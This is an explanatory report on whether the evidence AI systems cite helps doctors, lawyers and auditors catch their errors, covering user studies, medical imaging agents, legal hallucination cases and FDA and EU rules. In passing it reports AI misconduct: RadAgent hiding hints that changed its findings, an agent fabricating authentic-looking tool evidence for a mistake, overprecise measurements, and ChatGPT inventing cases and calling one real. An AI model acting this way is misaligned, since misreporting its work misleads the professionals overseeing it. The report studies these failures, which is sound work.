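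The experiment probably overstates how much harm an honest explanation would do. Participants heard that "a different AI will check the answer", but the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer. Its explanations were therefore closer to advocacy than to a second opinion, although it sometimes objected when the answer was wrong. The risk is still realistic, because a model that has to defend its own verdict is in the same position.

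Passages of a few paragraphs may leave out what a reader needs to judge a summary. When a fact was a summary or a list, such as the threats to an animal, readers of the full article were the most accurate. They were significantly more accurate than the explanation group (by 0.57 standard deviations), but their lead over the passage group could have been due to chance.

Irons and colleagues left out articles for which participants had opened too little of the supporting material, and replaced participants who repeatedly opened too little. The experiment therefore compares evidence that people have looked at, so it can't show how often they would choose to look.

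### Showing evidence for every option

People might decide better if they had no recommendation to defer to. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes Evaluative AI, in which a system shows evidence for and against each option and leaves the decision to the person. This resembles debate, which also gives people opposing evidence, but in Evaluative AI one system supplies both sides.

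Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version in *Towards the New XAI* that gives each piece of evidence x a weight for each option h:

weight = log( P(x | h) / P(x | not h) )

Suppose 60% of malignant nodules and 20% of benign ones have a jagged edge. A jagged edge has a weight of log(0.60 / 0.20), or about 1.1, in favor of malignancy. A smooth edge has a weight of log(0.40 / 0.80), or about −0.7, which counts against malignancy.

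Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. They chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the recommendation. A third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without a recommendation. For the groups without a recommendation, overreliance means agreeing with the model's hidden prediction when it was wrong. The Brier score measures the squared gap between the probabilities people gave and the truth, so lower is better.

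| | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence for one hidden prediction | Evidence for and against every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Overreliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Underreliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

Showing evidence for every option cut overreliance by about 20 points and raised underreliance by about 7, without measurably increasing the time people took. The Brier score improved slightly. As with sources and explanations, whether this reduces the total number of overreliance and underreliance errors depends on the model's accuracy. If people agreed with the model at the same rates, the ordinary recommendation would lead to fewer of these errors once the model was right on more than about 76% of houses.

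The method also can't correct a model whose evidence is wrong. For one house whose true price was high, the evidence clearly favored a medium price, and every participant whose reasoning the team examined in that condition chose medium.

A second experiment found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) had 375 people in Germany estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The Evaluative AI group could press one button for evidence in favor and another for evidence against.

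| What participants received | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.173 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 |
| No help | 0.200 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 |
| Evidence behind buttons (Evaluative AI) | 0.230 |

A person who always answered 50% would have scored 0.25. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant (p = 0.154), so the order in the table could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that Evaluative AI helped. Only 62.6% of its users looked at both sides of the evidence every time.

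Two differences may help explain the conflicting results. Le and colleagues showed people the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz made them ask for it. Kornowicz's model was also right about 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool, so following it was a reasonable strategy, whereas Le and colleagues chose houses on which following the model failed half the time.

Miller meant the approach for important decisions by people with time to think, but these experiments used laypeople on low-stakes tasks. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool that shows evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses, but Kornowicz notes that nobody had tested it on users. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2025), a long-running clinical case study, acknowledges that the approach takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

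### Images and expert readers

The experiments so far used text or tables and mostly tested members of the public, so they don't show whether a radiologist catches more errors with a cropped image and a ruler than without them.

Three of the 29 results that Fok and Weld compared come from image classification. Two of these experiments used maps that mark which parts of an image influenced the model, and one of the two also showed typical examples of each class. Neither led to better decisions than the people or the AI made alone. The third experiment showed similar images from the training data. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but they also did so when they saw only a recommendation and a confidence score.

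These results don't rule out that crops help. A map of influential regions shows which parts of the image the model relied on, which rarely tells a person whether the diagnosis is right. A ruler on a nodule gives evidence about the diagnosis itself, and a radiologist can check it. Fok and Weld do see a use for maps that reveal an obvious fault, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Even then, the patient may have cancer, so the doctor has to examine the scan from the start.

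Experts may also err in the opposite direction from laypeople, by relying on AI too little. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who formed their own opinion first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even when the AI was more accurate. In the study by Jethani and colleagues, the two radiologists who ranked image regions could tell good evidence from bad, but nobody tested whether the regions changed their diagnoses.

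### What spot checks can find

An organization doesn't need every reader to check every verdict in order to find out whether a system's evidence is usually good. It can check a random sample carefully. If a share q of all verdicts lacks support, the chance that n random checks include at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>

If 5% of verdicts lack support, the chance of finding at least one of them in 59 checks is 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 95%. The same chance requires 299 checks if 1% of verdicts lack support, and 2,995 if 0.1% do.

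The formula holds only if the checker recognizes every unsupported verdict. If checkers caught only 40% of them, as readers of model-written explanations did, they would need 149 checks instead of 59. If they caught 81%, as readers of passages did, they would need 73. An auditor should therefore check verdicts against the original tool outputs before reading the model's account of them.

A sample with no failures gives only limited reassurance. If a reviewer makes 59 checks and finds nothing wrong, the failure rate is probably below 5%, but it could easily be 2%. Estimating the rate takes a larger sample. For example, if the reviewer finds 20 failures in 400 checks, the rate is probably between about 3% and 8%.

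Failures may also cluster. If they all occur in one tenth of the cases, such as scans from an older machine, an overall failure rate of 5% means that half of the verdicts on those scans lack support. Checking five of those scans would then have a 97% chance of finding at least one unsupported verdict. An auditor who suspects such a group should sample it separately.

Spot checks protect few individuals directly. If a system gives 10,000 verdicts a month and 5% lack support, 59 checks will find about three of the 500. The other 497 remain until someone repairs the system or reviews its past verdicts.

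This kind of check tests support, because the auditor compares the claim with the evidence. It tests coverage only if the auditor also searches the rest of the scan or document. It doesn't test reliance, so a model that copies a nodule's size from last month's report can pass as long as the nodule hasn't grown.

To test whether a model relies on its evidence, an auditor has to change the evidence and see whether the answer changes. For example, the auditor could edit a scan so that a nodule measures 6 mm instead of 9 mm, then check whether the model still reports 9 mm. If the model ignores its evidence in 5% of cases, a random sample of 59 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor needs access to the model, which a doctor who receives only the finished report doesn't have, and must run each case several times because some models change their answers even when the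 input stays the same.

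## What do medicine and law require of the evidence behind an AI judgment?

The main rules in medicine and law call for evidence that is real, supports the judgment and can be checked by a responsible person. US guidance on medical software comes closest to also calling for evidence that the judgment relied on, because it says clinicians should learn which variables influenced a recommendation. But neither that guidance, nor US court rules, nor the EU's AI Act calls for an intervention test.

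### Software whose advice doctors can check

In the US, software that helps to diagnose or treat patients is often a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may have to clear or approve it before anyone can sell it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians. The FDA explains how it reads the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it last revised on January 29, 2026. The intended purpose of the software has to meet four conditions:

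1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on the software.

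The nodule system fails the first condition. The FDA's examples of failure include software that determines the size, shape or location of a suspected nodule, so such software is a device no matter how clear its crop and ruler are. Software that works from a radiologist's written findings can escape regulation, but only if it doesn't also analyze the scan. The type of input therefore matters before the quality of the evidence does.

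Software that advises on urgent decisions fails the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the FDA still hasn't defined which decisions are time-critical.

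For everything else, the FDA recommends that makers disclose the inputs, describe how they developed and validated the algorithm, and flag missing or unexpected patient data. One of its examples, a program that ranks depression treatments using clinical studies, falls short because it doesn't provide the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. The clinician therefore can't judge whether the studies support the ranking. Another program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, falls short partly because the clinician can't see what information it considered or understand "the key variables that influenced the recommendations."

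The second example comes close to a reliance requirement. The guidance also partly addresses coverage, since under it recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information." However, the guidance is not binding, and makers can meet the fourth condition in other ways. They can also sell software that fails the test if they follow the rules for devices.

### What medical agents put in front of a doctor

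Several recent agents return evidence that a radiologist could check. *CT-Navigator* (2026) can enlarge part of a CT slice, retrieve annotated slices as references and request measurements. To measure lung nodules, one model proposes boxes, a second program discards any outside the lungs, and the tool returns estimated sizes. A reading of 9 mm is therefore another model's estimate, and it can be wrong even if the tool really returned it.

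*RadAgent* (Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes reports on chest CT scans. It starts with a draft from another model, CT-Chat, then works through a checklist with ten tools and keeps a record that clinicians can inspect. Some tools outline organs or select slices, and others are models that answer questions about the scan. One of these models is CT-Chat itself, so the same model can produce a draft finding and then appear to confirm it. RadAgent scored about 22% and CT-Chat about 16% on a measure that balances missed findings against false alarms, averaged over 18 conditions. At that score, RadAgent's reports still need a lot of checking, though the record makes this easier.

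The team also tested whether the record shows what influenced a finding. For 1,000 scans, they added a true or false hint to the request, such as "I think the scan shows arterial wall calcification." When the hint was false, RadAgent kept 83.7% of its originally correct answers, compared with 58.9% for CT-Chat. When a hint changed RadAgent's finding, it acknowledged the hint in 37.0% of cases. In the other 63%, a clinician could read every tool call and find no mention of the hint that changed the result. CT-Chat never acknowledged a hint, but it writes only a report, with no intermediate steps in which to mention one.

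*MedOpenClaw and MedFlowBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find the right evidence in a complete medical imaging study. The agents use ordinary imaging software and must submit evidence, such as a slice number or coordinates, with each answer. A program checks this evidence against hidden reference annotations. The stricter of two scores gives credit for an answer only if its evidence passes this check.

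| Model | Task | Answer alone | Answer with correct evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Brain tumor type, MRI | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | Lung cancer, PET/CT | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | Response to treatment, MRI | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Brain tumor type, MRI | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lung cancer, PET/CT | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Response to treatment, MRI | 0.37 | 0.08 |

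On the brain scans, where tumors are large and easy to locate, the evidence was nearly as good as the answers. On the lung scans, GPT-5.5 answered 55% of the questions about the cancer correctly but gave an acceptable location in only 7% of cases. The low score doesn't prove that it guessed, because it may sometimes have detected the tumor but converted its position into the wrong coordinates. Still, a doctor who checked those coordinates would rarely find the tumor. Both models are older than the current ones.

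The failures also show how an agent can produce convincing evidence for a mistake. One agent discarded a nearly correct outline of a lung tumor from a segmentation tool, then marked a wrong point by hand and had the tool draw a new outline from there. The new outline was authentic tool output, but it only confirmed the agent's error. Another agent drew rough boxes on the screen, converted them to coordinates and reported lesion diameters in millimeters, which was more precise than the boxes could justify.

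Some systems let people inspect the evidence before anyone has measured whether this helps. *An Agentic AI Workflow for Liver Lesion Segmentation and Structured Radiology Reporting* (2026) presents an interface where radiologists can review outlines and measurements and edit the report before approving it. The study measured how well the system outlined lesions, but not how accurate the reports were or how usable doctors found them.

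### What experts found when they checked

DeepRare suggests diagnoses for rare diseases and cites papers, case reports and disease databases. According to the patient organization Global Genes, ten senior physicians reviewed 180 cases and judged 95.4% of the cited evidence reliable and directly relevant to the system's conclusions. The errors included realistic links to pages that don't exist and sources for a wrong diagnosis. This is a good result for authenticity and relevance, but relevant evidence may not support the diagnosis, because a sound paper about a disease doesn't establish that this patient has it. DeepRare put the correct disease first in about 57% of cases across its tests. The physicians did not assess whether the sources had influenced its ranking.

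In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) had models write about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse. They told three of the models to cite papers from PubMed, a database of medical research. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the three, cited 577 papers, of which 15.3% were relevant. Another 78.9% were real papers from unrelated fields, so a doctor who checked only that the papers existed would be misled.

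The team's own system answers from a network of facts linked to papers, and every paper it cited was from the right field. Three neurologists rated its answers easier to verify than those of a model without this evidence, by 0.67 to 1.65 points on a five-point scale. The paper also reports 99% agreement between claims and sources in an audit of 200 claims, but that figure counts every claim the source did not contradict. The judge model rated only 53% of the claims as directly established by the cited paper's abstract.

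In an intervention test, Ahmed and colleagues planted 15 false medical statements in the system's evidence, and it still answered correctly in 12 cases. They count this as resistance to error, which is good for safety, but it also means that those 12 answers did not follow the evidence supplied. The model may have read the false statement and rejected it, or answered from memory without using it. In two cases it accepted the false evidence. One of these answers stated that corticosteroids make Duchenne muscular dystrophy worse, when they are a standard treatment for it. A doctor could use the citation to trace the error, but only if they were suspicious enough to check it.

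For images, the equivalent test is to remove the disease from the picture. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports the failure described in its title. Specialists check the edited images because a badly erased lesion might still be visible. The study accepts an editing tool's erasures only if, for each of 36 erased images, most of the specialists find no lesion.

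A second model could check an AI's citations before a doctor sees them. It would need to check that each statement, such as one that a patient's heart is not enlarged, agrees with the patient's report and that the cited text supports it. Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026), in *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, found that general language models mostly checked only for agreement with the report. They accepted 83.0% of statements that agreed with the report but whose citations didn't support them. Models trained on examples of both kinds of error accepted 16.9%. Two radiologists independently labeled a sample of the reports, and their labels closely matched the automatic labels used for training. The checking models don't see the X-ray, so they can't catch an error in the report itself.

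### Legal research tools with real sources

Companies that sell legal databases have built AI tools that search the databases and cite the cases they find. In the Stanford-led study *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal questions and used them to test several of these tools in 2024. They counted a response as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support its claim. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives the hallucination rates as 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and 43% for GPT-4, a general model without access to a legal database.

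In one response, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from a 1992 Supreme Court decision. The decision did set that test, but the Court overruled it in 2022. A lawyer who read only the cited case would find that it supported the answer. This is a failure of coverage, because the response left out the later case.

These rates describe products from 2024. *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal research journal LLRX, advises caution because the study seems to have tested older versions. Newer tests of general research agents still found many unsupported citations, but those tests didn't cover the current legal products.

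### What courts expect a lawyer to check

US courts hold lawyers responsible for their citations, whichever tool produced them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawyers filed a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered that it was. The federal court in New York fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under that rule, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the court questioned them.

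In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations were fabricated. A few of the cited cases did not exist, and others were real but did not discuss the point at issue. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. They must check that each source is real and that it supports the claim, since a lawyer who only confirmed that the cases existed would have missed most of the errors. Opposing lawyers can catch problems in selected evidence only if they read it. In this case they had not reported the false quotations, and the court refused to award them their fees.

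Lawyers also have a limited duty to disclose unfavorable law. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer must tell the court about controlling law that directly opposes the client's position if the other side has not mentioned it. The rule would apply to the 2022 abortion decision, but not to a decision from another state that the court is free to ignore.

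### What the EU will ask of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and medical devices, as well as AI that helps judges research or apply the law. They generally don't include research tools that private lawyers use. The duties will start later than planned. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that count as high-risk because of how people use them, such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Those products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act.

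Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Providers and the organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. These logs can help establish authenticity, for example by showing that a measuring tool ran. But the Act doesn't generally require a system to record every tool output, or to sign its records so that outsiders can detect changes.

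Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and remain aware that they may trust it too much. This helps them question whether evidence supports a judgment, but the Act does not require each judgment to come with evidence. People who can override a system may still not check it, as the experiments on sources and explanations showed.

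The rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd from a photograph, is more specific. Two competent people must normally each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log must record the input that led to the match and who verified it. This rule comes closest to requiring support, because the reviewers have to confirm the particular result.

### Would any of these rules catch post-rationalization?

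Suppose a program recommends follow-up care based on written records. It cites the patient's age and a recent test result, but its recommendation depends on which hospital wrote the record. The cited facts are real and give a good medical reason for the advice.

Under the FDA's guidance, the program should fail the fourth condition because it hides a key variable. But this may be hard to detect. The guidance calls for makers to describe their logic and validation, and a maker could sincerely describe the variables the program was supposed to use. RadAgent's unacknowledged hints show that even a detailed record can omit an influence. Only a test that changed the hospital's name would expose the hidden variable, and the guidance does not call for one.

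A lawyer may choose an argument first and look for cases afterwards. The court rules would not detect this, and probably should not. The brief is still sound if the cases are real and support the argument, because the judge can read them and decide independently.

The AI Act's oversight and logging duties would not reliably catch the program either, since its log could show that it retrieved the test result but not that the result made no difference. Article 86 goes further by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them and rest on a high-risk system's output. The organization must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. In the earlier loan example, a bank that blamed the late payment when the address determined the decision would arguably be giving a false explanation. Giving a true one therefore seems to require knowing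 what the system relied on, but the article doesn't specify how the bank should find out.

A hospital or bank can ask for more than the law requires. Its purchase contract could require the supplier to change the cited facts in a sample of cases, rerun the system and report how often the recommendation changed.
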